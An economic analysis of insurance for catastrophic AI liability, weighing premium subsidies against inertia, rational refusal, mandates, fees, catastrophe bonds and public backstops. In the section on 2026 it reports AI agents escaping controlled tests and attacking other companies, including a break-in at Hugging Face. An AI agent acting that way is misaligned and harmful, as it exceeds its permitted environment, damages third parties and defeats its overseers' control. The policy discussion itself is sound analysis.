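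Much of the money paid out by a subsidized policy would replace payments that the developer would have made anyway. Without insurance, the victims of the smaller disaster would still receive their $20 billion from the developer. The policy helps victims only in the larger disaster, when it adds $20 billion to what they can collect, a benefit worth $40 million a year on average. If the insurer charged 2.5 times the fair premium, the state would pay $400 million a year to provide that benefit, and the other $360 million would go to the insurer's loading.

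Outside pressure can have the same effect as a subsidy. In the original example, full cover at the fair premium costs $1 billion but saves shareholders only $100 million. If customers who bring in $900 million of profit a year refused to deal with an uninsured developer, the developer would break even by buying the cover. Customers have an obvious reason to demand cover for their own losses, but much less reason to demand it for strangers who might die in an epidemic.

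Lenders also want to protect themselves, but debt doesn't always make a company more willing to insure. *Corporate Insurance with Safety Loadings* (2023) presents a model in which a company generally insures when it has a little risky debt. When it has a lot, its decision depends on the size of the loading. The paper corrects a conclusion drawn from an earlier model, that a company with risky debt buys cover at a loaded price only when the debt is high enough. The result for heavy debt fits the judgment-proof argument, since creditors would then bear more of any loss.

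The strongest outside pressure would be a law that made insurance compulsory. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to lose $1,000 without insurance. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the fair premium is $5,000. The extra $4,000 pays for harm that victims would otherwise bear, which is why few people would buy the cover voluntarily.

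### When the developer may not be liable

All these calculations assume that the courts would hold the developer liable. Shavell shows that under a negligence rule, nobody has reason to buy liability insurance if the required standard of care is clear, because it is cheaper to meet the standard and owe nothing.

If the law requires the $80 million precaution, taking it removes the shareholders' whole $100 million expected loss instead of half of it. The developer therefore takes it and has no use for insurance. The world is safer than under strict liability, but if the disaster happens anyway, the victims get nothing from the developer or an insurer. In this case, low uptake would be weak evidence of carelessness, and there would be almost no cover to subsidize.

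Real standards are seldom clear, particularly for a new technology. Shavell notes that risk-averse companies may insure when they cannot be sure how a court would judge them. But uncertainty can also cause disagreement about the price. Suppose the developer's lawyers think there is a 10% chance that a court would hold it liable for the $500 billion disaster, while the insurer assumes 30%. The premium the insurer considers fair is then three times what the developer considers fair, and the necessary subsidy rises from 90% to almost 97%. If they agreed on either figure, the subsidy would stay at 90%.

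Friedman's own proposal has the same weakness. He would make AI companies jointly responsible for catastrophic damages that the company at fault cannot pay. He concedes that the other companies would have little to fear if courts rarely found anyone liable.

### Expecting a rescue

A developer may also have less to insure if it expects the government to keep it alive and let its shareholders keep their stake. A 50% chance of this kind of rescue cuts the shareholders' expected loss from $100 million a year to $50 million. The subsidy then has to be at least 95% at the fair premium, or 98% at 2.5 times that price. If the state compensates the victims but lets the company fail, the shareholders still lose their $50 billion, and the calculations above do not change.

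Friedman gives some reasons why it could be wise to keep a developer going after it has caused a catastrophe. The company might be close to an important advance in safety, or be best able to limit further harm. If it collapsed, its staff and technology might end up with less scrupulous owners or a foreign competitor. He uses these points to explain why other AI companies might have to contribute before the one at fault has run out of money, but they are equally good arguments for a government bailout. They are not evidence that developers are counting on one. A government could also save the company's staff and models while letting its shareholders lose their whole investment, in which case the shareholders would have as much reason to insure as they would without a bailout.

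Government rescue has weakened demand for other kinds of insurance. Froot (1999), in *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, reports that the American government had spent an average of $8 billion a year on disaster relief since the late 1970s, far more than reinsurers' average annual losses on American catastrophe cover. Private companies used to sell flood insurance before federal relief removed most of the incentive to buy it. Like Trout and colleagues, Froot doubts that a government could credibly promise not to help. In the AI example, even if everyone believed such a promise, the necessary subsidy would only fall back to 90%.

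### Bearing the loss on purpose

A company that self-insures chooses to pay for losses itself. This is often sensible for losses it can afford. A developer that bears the $2 billion risk itself pays $20 million a year on average instead of $50 million for insurance, although it may have to pay the full $2 billion at once.

The oil company BP is the best-known example. Most large oil companies used to insure large losses and bear small ones themselves. Doherty and Smith (2020), in *Corporate Insurance Strategy*, first published in 1993, explain why BP moved away from this practice. Its size gave it some of an insurer's ability to absorb large losses. After a deadly explosion at BP's Texas refinery in 2005, Insurance Insider's *BP’s strategy will limit industry bill* reported that BP would bear most of the liabilities itself.

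BP could afford to self-insure. A developer with $50 billion that claims to self-insure against a $500 billion disaster is uninsured for nine-tenths of the loss, which the victims would bear. Anyone judging a developer's decision would therefore need to compare its available assets with the losses it claims to cover. A separate fund for claims would make the promise more convincing, because a developer racing its competitors has a strong incentive to spend its spare cash on computers.

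Several companies can also share their losses. Suppose five developers agree to split any $2 billion claim equally. Each still pays $20 million a year on average. Its share of a single claim falls to $400 million, but its yearly chance of contributing rises from 1% to nearly 5% if the disasters are unrelated. No outside insurer charges a loading, although the group would still have administrative costs. Each developer also has a reason to watch the other four. Friedman points out that many large American law firms belong to mutuals of this sort despite competing fiercely. AI developers might find it harder to let their rivals inspect their safeguards.

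### The largest losses often go uninsured

AI developers would not be unusual if they left their worst risks uninsured. Froot studied more than 4,000 layers of catastrophe reinsurance that one broker had arranged between 1970 and 1998. A layer covers losses between two amounts, for example from $450 million to $600 million. Insurers reinsured a high share of moderate losses, but less than 30% of each extra dollar of loss once a disaster cost the industry about $8 billion, an event with a yearly probability of roughly 9%. This is the reverse of what an insurer with a limited budget should do when cover is fairly priced. If cash is most valuable after the worst losses, it should cover those first and leave the smaller ones uncovered. Froot cites Doherty and Smith's finding of the same pattern outside the insurance industry, where corporate cover was very limited for losses between $10 million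 and $500 million, and almost non-existent above that.

Price is part of the explanation. In 1997 USAA, a large American home and car insurer, extended its hurricane cover with a catastrophe bond. The investors' expected loss was 0.63% of the money at risk, and they received 5.76% for taking the risk, or 9.1 times the fair premium. California's public earthquake insurer paid 6.3 times the fair premium for a reinsurance contract in 1996. These prices are from the 1990s, but they make the multiple of 2.5 assumed for the AI policy look optimistic, especially since engineers can model hurricanes far better than anyone can model an AI disaster. At 9.1 times the fair premium, the $2 billion policy would cost $182 million a year and would have to avert over $16 billion of indirect costs to be worth buying.

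Froot considers eight explanations for the low cover and high prices, including government aid and people's neglect of rare events. He finds restricted supply the most convincing, meaning that reinsurers had too little capital, or enough market power to keep prices high. The published version of *The market for catastrophe risk* reaches the same conclusion. Prices jumped after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and the ratio of premiums to expected losses took about six years to start falling.

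One of Froot's tests is less convincing than he suggests. Insurers with the most exposure to hurricanes faced the biggest rises in reinsurance prices after Hurricane Andrew and cut their cover the most. Froot attributes this to a shortage of capital, but it could also have happened if reinsurers had decided that hurricanes were more dangerous than they had thought.

If Froot is right about supply, more capital would lower the price of catastrophe cover and more companies would buy it. But AI developers would have reason to buy more cover only for losses they could survive. In the $500 billion example, even if extra capital brought the price down to the fair premium, shareholders would pay $1 billion a year to save themselves $100 million.

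## Is low uptake partly inertia, and how could one tell?

A developer may also lack cover because nobody there has looked into it. Every year, large companies renew a set of policies, known as their insurance programme, and the easiest option is to keep the same ones. Inertia here means failing to buy cover that would serve the company's interests because nobody reconsiders the programme.

Suppose the $2 billion policy costs $50 million a year and would be worth $55 million a year to a developer. If the developer has never asked for a quote, it loses $5 million a year through inertia. It would lose nothing if the policy were worth only $30 million a year to it, because it would turn the policy down even after a review.

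A company can miss a bargain without making a mistake. Suppose a review costs $1 million and has a one-in-fifty chance of finding a gain of $5 million a year. The review is worth $100,000 a year on average and takes ten years to pay for itself, so a busy company could reasonably skip it.

The difference matters to a government because it could overcome inertia with a deadline or a compulsory quote, which would cost far less than paying 60% of the premium.

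### Mistakes that a review would not correct

A developer can also consider the policy carefully and still misjudge it. Trout's 2025 article discusses several biases that could have this effect.

One explanation for low uptake is neglect of rare events. Trout cites research showing that people either exaggerate very small probabilities or round them down to zero. A manager who treats a 1% chance as zero will turn the policy down even at the fair premium.

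An overconfident founder may accept that the average developer has a 1% yearly chance of disaster but believe that her own company's chance is 0.1%. She then values the expected payout at $2 million a year instead of $20 million. If the cover brings her no other benefit, the state would have to pay 96% of the $50 million premium to persuade her, compared with 60% if she believed her company's chance was also 1%.

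In auctions, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, a problem called the winner's curse. Trout applies the idea to the race between AI developers. Suppose five developers each have a true chance of disaster of 1%, but their estimates range from 0.5% to 1.5%. The estimates may be right on average, but the developer with the lowest one has the least reason to slow down, so it is likely to be in the lead.

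Managers may also have short horizons. A manager who expects to stay for three years faces roughly a 3% chance of the disaster in that time, but the premiums would certainly take $150 million out of the profits on which the board judges her, so she may turn the policy down even if it would benefit the company.

Reminding these people to review their insurance would not change their minds. Better evidence about the risk might persuade the overconfident founder, and a different bonus scheme might persuade the manager.

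Trout has direct evidence that AI companies neglect safety, but none of it concerns insurance. He cites press reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and he notes that OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70% thought safety research should have a higher priority. Competition could explain the companies' behaviour without any bias, and Trout himself presents it as evidence of a damaging race.

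Trout's psychological claims are mostly inferences from other settings. He bases the claim about overconfidence on research into technology founders in general, and the claim about short horizons on sociological studies of how organisations manage dangerous technologies. He argues for the winner's curse from theory. He also infers that people with these tendencies buy too little insurance, but gives no example of an AI company that did.

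Some of his evidence weakens the claim that developers round the danger down to zero. He quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and OpenAI's Sam Altman as warning of "lights out for all of us". People who say this in public may still give little thought to a $2 billion liability claim, or assume that a rival will cause the disaster.

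### Rival predictions

Missing supply, rational refusal and inertia would all leave a developer with little cover, but developers would react differently to a change in circumstances.

| Change | Missing supply | Rational refusal | Inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's price falls | Little more cover, because insurers have little more to sell | The developer buys once the price is below what the cover is worth to it | Little response until somebody reviews the programme |
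| A salient accident happens | More requests for cover, but insurers may offer less | More buying only if the accident changes the developer's estimate of its risk or liability | More buying even if the accident revealed nothing new |
| Liability becomes stricter | More requests, and perhaps less cover on offer | More buying for losses the developer could survive, but little for larger ones | Little response unless the new law prompts a review |
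| A default or deadline forces a choice | Little effect | The developer declines | More buying, and most buyers keep the cover |
| A temporary subsidy ends | Cover lasts only if insurers have learned to sell it at a price developers will pay | Uptake falls back | Uptake persists |

A default is what happens if the developer does nothing. A broker could test for inertia by changing the default, for example by adding catastrophe cover to every renewal unless the developer struck it out. This test would be easy to run because it changes neither the price nor the risk.

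Ending a temporary subsidy would be a more expensive way to test for inertia. Suppose the state pays 60% of the $50 million annual premium for three years, so developers pay $20 million a year. One developer values the policy at $30 million a year and another at $55 million, but the second had never looked into it. Both buy. When the subsidy ends, the first developer drops the policy and the second keeps it. The state has spent $180 million to gain one lasting buyer, and it might have gained that buyer by requiring a broker to send the company a quote.

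The first developer might keep its cover after the subsidy ends out of inertia, because the policy is already part of its insurance programme, so renewal wouldn't prove that the cover was worth buying. Inertia seems an unlikely explanation if the bill jumps from $20 million to $50 million, since someone would have to approve the increase. If the state withdrew the subsidy over ten years, the yearly increases would be easier to overlook.

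The table also leaves out the biases. An overconfident founder would opt out of default cover and drop the policy when the subsidy ended, just as a developer with good reasons to refuse would. So even when these tests show that a developer chose deliberately, they don't show whether it chose well.

A change in behaviour after an accident is particularly ambiguous evidence of inertia. Nuclear operators have shared a layer of cover under the Price-Anderson Act since 1975, though they pay into it only after an accident. According to Trout, they set up a mutual and an effective system of self-regulation only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Inertia could explain the delay, but the operators may also have acted when they did because the accident gave them new information about the danger or exposed them to a public backlash. Trout instead attributes the delay to a failure of competitors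 to act together, which could also explain the timing.

### How large companies buy terrorism cover

Terrorism insurance is a closer comparison than most other cover, because the buyers are companies and the losses are rare and hard to predict. *Corporate Demand for Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, 2015) compares how American companies buy it with how they buy ordinary property cover. The figures here come from the 2013 working-paper version.

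A 2002 law requires American insurers to offer terrorism cover alongside property policies, and companies can accept or refuse it. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues used data from the broker Marsh on the policies its American clients held in 2007. Of the 1,808 companies with at least $1 million of insured property, 1,064 (59%) held terrorism cover. The share ranged from 17% in mining to 78% in real estate.

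Insurers had to offer the cover to the other 744 companies, so at least one person at each company had an occasion to think about it. Some may have refused out of habit, but it is unlikely that all of them overlooked it.

To measure the effect of price, the researchers had to account for companies and insurers negotiating price and quantity together. A company in a dangerous location may pay a high price and still buy a lot of cover, so a simple comparison could make high prices appear to increase demand.

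The study therefore first predicts each company's price from two measures of its insurer's finances: how well the insurer's assets cover its debts and how profitable its operations are. These affect what it costs the insurer to take on risk, but they should have no direct effect on how much cover the company wants. The study then relates the amount of cover to this predicted price, allowing for the company's size, industry, region and financial strength.

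The method fails if the insurer's finances affect demand in some other way. For example, a cautious company might both buy more cover and choose a stronger insurer. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found no sign of this kind of problem in statistical checks, but they concede that such checks give only limited support.

In two-stage estimates using 141 companies and 15 insurers, Michel-Kerjan and colleagues report that a 10% rise in price reduces property cover by 2.1% and terrorism cover by 1.3%. Across all their methods, the price elasticity ranges from −0.19 to −0.36 for property and from −0.11 to −0.25 for terrorism. They conclude that companies respond weakly to price, especially when buying terrorism cover.

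These figures probably understate the response. The study measures cover as a share of the company's insured property, so its results are better read as percentage points. On average, companies in the sample covered 44% of their property's value with ordinary insurance and 35% with terrorism insurance. Relative to these averages, the same 10% price rise reduces ordinary cover by about 5% and terrorism cover by about 4%. Demand still changes by less than price, but the gap between the two kinds of insurance looks smaller.

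If demand responded in the same way to a large price cut, a subsidy of 60% of the premium would raise average terrorism cover from 35% to about 48% of insured property. The state would also be subsidising the 35% that companies were already buying.

The estimates apply only to companies that had bought both kinds of insurance. They show how much cover these companies choose, but not what would persuade a company with no cover to buy some. They therefore don't support Michel-Kerjan and colleagues' suggestion that more companies would probably buy terrorism cover after another large attack, even at much higher prices.

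Companies that were better able to absorb losses bought less insurance. The measure was a solvency ratio, which compares profit and depreciation with debts. A 10% higher ratio was associated with 0.1% less property cover and 0.3% less terrorism cover. These effects are very small, and the ability to meet short-term debts made no significant difference. The results are consistent with rational refusal, but on this evidence financial strength explains little of the variation in cover.

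Size mattered more. A company with twice as much insured property covered a share about seven percentage points smaller, by the study's estimates, for both kinds of insurance. This may be because larger companies have property in more places, better risk managers or easier access to cash. However, Michel-Kerjan and colleagues reported in a 2009 draft that larger companies were more likely to have some catastrophe cover.

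Terrorism policies also differ from AI catastrophe cover in two ways. They typically exclude chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They also protect the buyer's own property, so an uninsured company suffers the damage itself, whereas much of the damage an uninsured AI developer causes can fall on outsiders.

### Why a weak response to price does not prove inertia

A company that never reviews its insurance will not respond to a higher price. A company whose lender, supplier or customer insists on the cover will also keep buying the required amount, unless the price rises so much that it would rather give up the contract.

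Companies may also ignore changes in the price of terrorism cover because it is a small expense. Those in the study paid an average of $0.63 for each $1,000 of terrorism cover and $4.94 for each $1,000 of property cover, so a 10% rise in the terrorism price would add about six cents per $1,000. A developer would have more reason to notice a 10% rise on the $2 billion policy, which would add $5 million a year.

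Michel-Kerjan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that risk managers may buy too much cover because they fear being blamed for a large uninsured loss. The same fear could make them keep a policy when its price goes up. It is also a reason to doubt that corporate habits always lead to too little insurance.

New York provides evidence against simple inertia. The share of property that companies insured against terrorism was about 21 percentage points higher in the New York metropolitan area than in the Midwestern comparison region. In the 2009 draft, Michel-Kerjan and colleagues reported that terrorism cover cost twice as much in New York as in the rest of the country, but that buyers there were only half as sensitive to its price. These companies seem to have responded to a danger they took seriously, though the memory of September 11 may have led some to exaggerate it.

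Homeowners respond to price more strongly than companies do. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues cite an elasticity of −1.9 for household hurricane insurance, and estimates from −0.62 to −0.99 for flood insurance. A weak response to price does not necessarily indicate inertia, since companies with full-time risk managers are unlikely to be more inert than families. More plausibly, companies face contractual requirements that families do not.

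The terrorism data cover only one year, so they cannot show whether companies were slow to adjust. A better test would follow the same buyers over several years and compare them with new buyers who had no policy to renew.

### What household studies can say about companies

Benjamin Handel (2013) made this kind of comparison in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*. A large American employer changed its health plans and required all employees to choose again. In later years their choices carried over unless they changed them. Prices then changed so much that, for some employees, one plan was worse than another whatever their medical bills turned out to be. Most of those already in the worse plan stayed, while new employees, who had no earlier choice to carry over, chose differently. Handel estimated that the average employee behaved as if switching plans cost about $2,000.

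*Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) describes a natural experiment with defaults. New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose between cheaper car insurance with a limited right to sue and more expensive insurance with a full right. In New Jersey, the limited right was the default, and about 20% of drivers chose the full right. In Pennsylvania, the full right was the default, and about 75% kept it. Some drivers may have taken the default as official advice, so inattention may not explain the whole gap.

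In both studies, people stayed with an option that someone else had already set up for them. A frontier developer would probably show less inertia than employees choosing a health plan, because it employs specialists, its broker has a commercial interest in suggesting new policies, and senior managers would have to approve a $50 million premium.

But buying catastrophe cover also takes more work than choosing a different option on a form. The developer would have to approach many insurers, let them examine its models and negotiate terms that nobody has used before. Responsibility may be split between a risk manager who understands insurance and researchers who understand the danger. Trout adds that young companies tend to have less developed risk management. The household studies show that inertia can be strong even when better options are easy to get, but they can't be used to estimate how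 strong it is at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Did developers seek more cover in 2026?

In 2026, developers' AI agents attacked other companies during tests that went wrong, and OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Either development could have prompted developers to review their insurance. If inertia had been the main obstacle and suitable cover was on sale, some should then have bought new cover.

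There is no clear public evidence that developers have bought more cover. This is only weak evidence that they haven't, because developers rarely announce insurance purchases. They also usually renew their policies only once a year, so some may still buy more at their next renewal.

The incidents were also a weak test of inertia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that agents had escaped controlled tests and attacked companies, but Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* notes that no damage was reported. A developer could respond by fixing its test environments without changing its insurance. Developers also learned more about how their agents behave, so one that bought cover afterwards might have been refusing it rationally until the risk looked greater.

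Insurers also reacted to the incidents. Reuters reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley, which all sell cyber insurance, were reviewing their policy language. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* warns that companies with poor oversight of autonomous AI may face exclusions or much higher premiums. But Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage arm, said in a newspaper report carried by the Hindustan Times that capacity was too small but "that is changing". Because demand and supply are both shifting, the amount of cover could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to inertia.

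The dates make it even harder to separate the effect of the incidents from that of the share offerings. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Anthropic filed confidentially for its offering on June 1. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's filing became public on October 26, as IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reports. If Anthropic bought cover between July and October, it could have been responding to the incidents, the offering or both.

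The filing is better evidence about inertia, because whoever wrote its warning about insurers' capacity had to think about Anthropic's cover. OpenAI and Anthropic had also considered paying claims with investors' money, so people at both companies had very likely thought about the problem. Some inertia is still possible, because the people who describe a gap in cover to investors may not be the ones who decide whether to fill it.

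A company preparing to sell shares may focus on other kinds of insurance first. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which protects a company's leaders when someone sues them over their decisions. Anthropic may be buying more cover, or insurers may be charging more for it. Either way, this insurance is not designed to compensate the victims of an epidemic.

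Investors do not seem to have insisted on catastrophe cover. Bloomberg Law says Anthropic's offering reportedly attracted orders for six times as many shares as were available. Investors may have allowed for the uninsured risk in the price they were willing to pay, but Anthropic evidently did not need to insure it to find buyers.

Even a purchase just before a share offering would be hard to interpret. The Hindustan Times report describes insurers selling specialist policies to major AI companies as a way to reassure regulators and investors. A policy that covers only a small part of the possible loss still shows that an outside company has assessed the risk and is willing to take some of it. A developer might buy such a policy to help its reputation without wanting to pay for $2 billion of cover.

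### Too few companies for a statistical test

A handful of developers is too few for a statistical test. Suppose each of five developers had a 50% chance of buying more insurance in 2026 anyway, because its business was growing. The probability that at least four would do so is 6/32, or about 19%, so four purchases out of five would be weak evidence that the incidents had any effect.

An experiment would face the same problem. Suppose the government chose two of the five developers at random to receive a deadline, and only those two bought cover. Even a result that clear would happen by chance one time in ten if exactly two developers were going to buy anyway, because there are ten possible pairs. Researchers usually want a probability of no more than one in twenty. The developers also follow the same news and may use the same brokers, so their decisions are not independent.

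Before paying a subsidy, a government could ask developers which quotes they had sought, what price and exclusions insurers had offered, and who had turned the offers down and why. Developers would have an incentive to describe past refusals in whatever way brought in the most money, so officials would need documents written before anyone proposed a subsidy. A rejected quote in those documents would point to a deliberate choice rather than inertia. If the documents contained no quotes, officials could require the developer to get one and see whether it bought the cover without a subsidy.

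## What could justify public money, and is a subsidy the right tool?

Before supporting public spending, economists usually look for a market failure, a situation in which people pursuing their own interests leave society worse off than it could be. A developer's lack of insurance does not justify spending taxpayers' money on its own. Three market failures could apply to catastrophic AI harm, and inertia is a fourth possible problem. Other tools act on each of these problems directly, whereas a premium subsidy only lowers the price the developer pays.

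| Problem | Tools that act on it directly | What a premium subsidy would do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does not pay for all the harm it may cause outsiders | Clearer liability, a fee based on risk, compulsory insurance | Compensate more victims at taxpayers' expense |
| Many losses could arrive together and exceed private capital | A mutual, catastrophe bonds, a public backstop | Attract some capital by raising what insurers earn |
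| One insurer pays to study the risk and its rivals copy the result | Public data, support for the first buyers | Pay for the study indirectly, through premiums |
| Nobody at the developer has reviewed its insurance | A deadline, compulsory insurance, a temporary subsidy | Prompt a review at a high price |

### Harm that falls on outsiders

The developer worth $50 billion, with a 0.2% yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster, causes $1 billion of expected harm a year, and other people bear $900 million of it. Economists call this an externality, and the usual remedy is to make the company pay. Clearer liability is the first step, because insurance covers only what the developer legally owes. But no court can collect more than the developer owns. To charge it for harm beyond that, the state has to make it pay before the disaster, through a fee or compulsory insurance.

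Trout (2024) designed such a fee in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pay the government for each training run, based on the run's risk. In return, the government would cover the losses that private insurers cannot. Trout compares the fee to a Pigouvian tax, which charges an activity for the harm it does to others.

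To set the fee, the government has to estimate a risk that developers understand better than it does. Trout would survey experts every year, most of them independent but some from the developers, and pay them by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will say. An answer earns more if it proves more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = log(share who gave it ÷ share predicted to give it).

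Suppose 20% of the experts put the yearly chance of disaster at 1%, but the experts had predicted, on average, that only 10% would give that answer. The answer then scores log 2, which is above zero. People who hold a view tend to think it more common than others do, so they expect an honest answer to score well. Developers would still gain from a low fee, and Trout suggests the government could ignore a developer's answers when it sets that developer's fee.

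The method rewards experts for honesty rather than accuracy. If most of them sincerely underestimate the danger, the fee will be too low, and there is no record of disasters against which to check their estimates. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. He would spend the revenue on safety research, with larger public top-ups for projects that many developers support.

Compulsory insurance would collect the money through premiums instead. In his 2025 article, Trout recommends a narrow mandate that would apply to a few major developers, cover only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, and stop developers from meeting the requirement with an insurer they own (a captive). He hopes it would produce one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual.

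A law that requires developers to buy cover that nobody sells effectively bans their business. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, therefore proposes letting the industry try to form a mutual first, while the government only signals that it would not attack the project. If that failed, the state could make the cover compulsory and more or less force insurers to provide it through a joint underwriting company, a shared pool for cover that is otherwise unavailable.

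Under Friedman's proposal, if one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of the harm, the other developers would owe the rest. They would pay nothing in advance. A formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue would set their shares. He borrows the idea from the state funds that pay a failed insurer's claims.

A developer might take less care if its rivals had to pay for the harm it caused. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals would pay only after the developer at fault had nothing left. If lawmakers wanted to keep that developer in business, its rivals' payments could be loans that it had to repay. He also points out that a developer that can't pay all the damages it owes already leaves the rest to the public, while rivals who had to pay the rest would have a reason to monitor it.

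That is a reasonable answer on incentives, but the developers still couldn't cover the loss. Five developers worth $50 billion each have $250 billion between them, half the cost of the $500 billion disaster, and a disaster that discredited the industry would shrink that sum. The formula also reflects a developer's size better than its care, so a developer that doubled its safety spending could owe the same share as before. Trout criticises American nuclear fees for the same fault, because they depended on a plant's maximum power and gave operators no reason to run it more carefully.

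### Losses too large for private insurers

A mutual owned by five developers cannot spread a loss that hits all five at once. Trout concedes that pooling works poorly for rare and severe events, and he expects a mutual to help mainly by preventing them. The money for the largest claims therefore still has to come from outside the mutual.

Reti and Weil, writing in AI Frontiers, propose raising the money for claims from investors through catastrophe bonds. The developer would set up a separate company to hold the investors' money in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, which works like a premium. If a defined disaster happened, some or all of the money would go towards claims and the investors would lose it. The coupon would be higher for developers that scored badly on an independent index of safety practices, which somebody would first have to create.

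Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the investors' money a year. They add four to six times that amount as the investors' reward, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. The $2 billion policy has a 1% yearly risk, so the same formula gives 5% to 7%, or $100 million to $140 million a year. That is at least twice the $50 million price assumed so far.

Five developers might pay about $10 million each, enough to support $350 million to $500 million of cover. They would all share this cover, which is not much more than OpenAI reportedly has on its own. A 60% subsidy would raise the total paid from $50 million to $125 million, enough to support roughly $0.9 billion to $1.25 billion of cover. The state would pay $75 million a year, assuming that investors would not ask for more as the market grew.

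Investors might well ask for more, because an AI disaster would probably also lower the price of AI shares, whereas a hurricane has little effect on the stock market. Reti and Weil reply that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology companies.

Choosing what triggers a payout is also difficult. Court judgments are accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would release the money quickly, but it is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses avoids arguments over blame, but gives each developer less reason to be careful.

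Only the state has enough money to cover losses beyond what investors and developers can provide. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reserves government schemes for strictly uninsurable risks. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers: compulsory liability insurance for frontier developers, an industry-run pool, and federally backed reinsurance for extreme events. The pool would absorb recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe. It is a strange choice for these losses, because they are the ones private insurers cover best. The nuclear scheme instead puts the industry's shared layer above private insurance, where capital is scarcer.

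CSIS also wants federal money to cover losses beyond those the industry covers, but would introduce it in stages. Officials would first collect data on losses and identify what insurers refuse to cover. The law would then have to define which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. To show the danger of vague wording, CSIS cites a dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a 2017 cyberattack. The dispute involved about $1.4 billion and was not settled until 2024.

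CSIS says its backstop would cost nothing if a private market develops without help. That holds if Congress keeps the backstop in reserve and brings it into force only if private cover fails to appear. Once in force, it would have to pay for a large enough disaster even if the private market were doing well. A promise made in advance still has an advantage over a rescue, as Trout and colleagues point out, because the government can ask for something in return.

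### Knowledge that rivals can copy

Suppose an insurer must spend $40 million to work out how a frontier model could cause a disaster and which safeguards would prevent it. Rivals can copy much of what it learned by looking at its prices and conditions, then undercut it because they don't have $40 million to recover. Each insurer would therefore rather wait for another to do the research first.

The state could pay the $40 million itself and publish the results, which would cost far less than the $450 million needed to subsidise the $2 billion policy at 60% for five developers over three years. But there is a case for subsidising the first few policies instead, on condition that the insurer shares its findings. An insurer with $2 billion of its own money at stake has a stronger reason to judge the risk correctly than a researcher on a grant, who loses little if the model is wrong.

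Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest a cheaper source of knowledge: an exercise for AI disasters similar to one in the American terrorism insurance programme. Each year, the Treasury describes an imagined attack and requires most of the relevant insurers to estimate their losses. The 2026 scenario combines a plane crashed into data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Carpenter and colleagues put the cost of the existing programme at $4 million to $7 million a year.

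Such an exercise could show insurers how many of their policies one faulty model would affect, but it estimates a disaster's cost rather than its likelihood. The insurer of the $2 billion policy mainly needs the likelihood, because its loss is capped at $2 billion.

Reports of accidents and near misses would provide more evidence about likelihood. CSIS proposes an incident database that would combine anonymous, voluntary reports of routine incidents with compulsory reports of severe ones. An Illinois law adopted in July 2026 already requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents within three days. Other information may have to come from government tests. Trout and colleagues argue that no private evaluator could measure how much a model helps people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

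A deadline could overcome a developer's inertia, and CSIS proposes one for insurers too. By then, they would have to declare whether each line of insurance covers or excludes AI, much as Lloyd's of London began requiring for cyber risk in 2019. A developer that learned its main liability policy excluded AI would have an obvious reason to look for more cover. CSIS concedes that some insurers would respond to the deadline by adding exclusions.

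### Who would pay under each proposal?

| Proposal | Who pays | Who must take part | Who bears the largest losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's narrow mandate | Developers, through premiums | A few major developers | The shared insurer, up to the policy limit |
| Trout's government fee | Developers, for each training run | Developers above a computing threshold | The government |
| Stetler's three tiers | Developers and the industry pool, then the government | Frontier developers | The government |
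| Catastrophe bonds in AI Frontiers | Developers, through coupons | Nobody, unless regulators require it | Investors, up to the sum they put in |
| Friedman's shared liability | The developer at fault, then its rivals | Frontier developers | The rivals, as far as they can pay |
| CSIS's staged backstop | The industry, then the government | Congress would decide | The government |

None of these plans centers on subsidizing developers' premiums, although Stetler includes subsidized American crop insurance among his models. They would mostly have developers pay for more of the risk they create. A premium subsidy uses taxpayers' money, so it needs a further justification.

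### The insurer as inspector

The most persuasive justification for a subsidy is that insurance might make disasters less likely. An insurer with $2 billion at stake can send engineers to inspect the developer, charge more for poor safeguards, or refuse to sell until the developer fixes a fault. People who might have died in an epidemic benefit from these precautions without paying for them. Economists often support subsidies for purchases that benefit strangers, such as vaccinations.

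Trout says insurance has a net regulatory effect when it brings a company closer to the right level of care than it would be uninsured. Without insurance, the company's level of care depends on liability, the market and its own interests. Insurance makes the company less careful through moral hazard, but the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions make it more careful. There is a net regulatory effect only if the second influence is stronger. If the company would already take the right amount of care without insurance, the insurer has nothing to correct.

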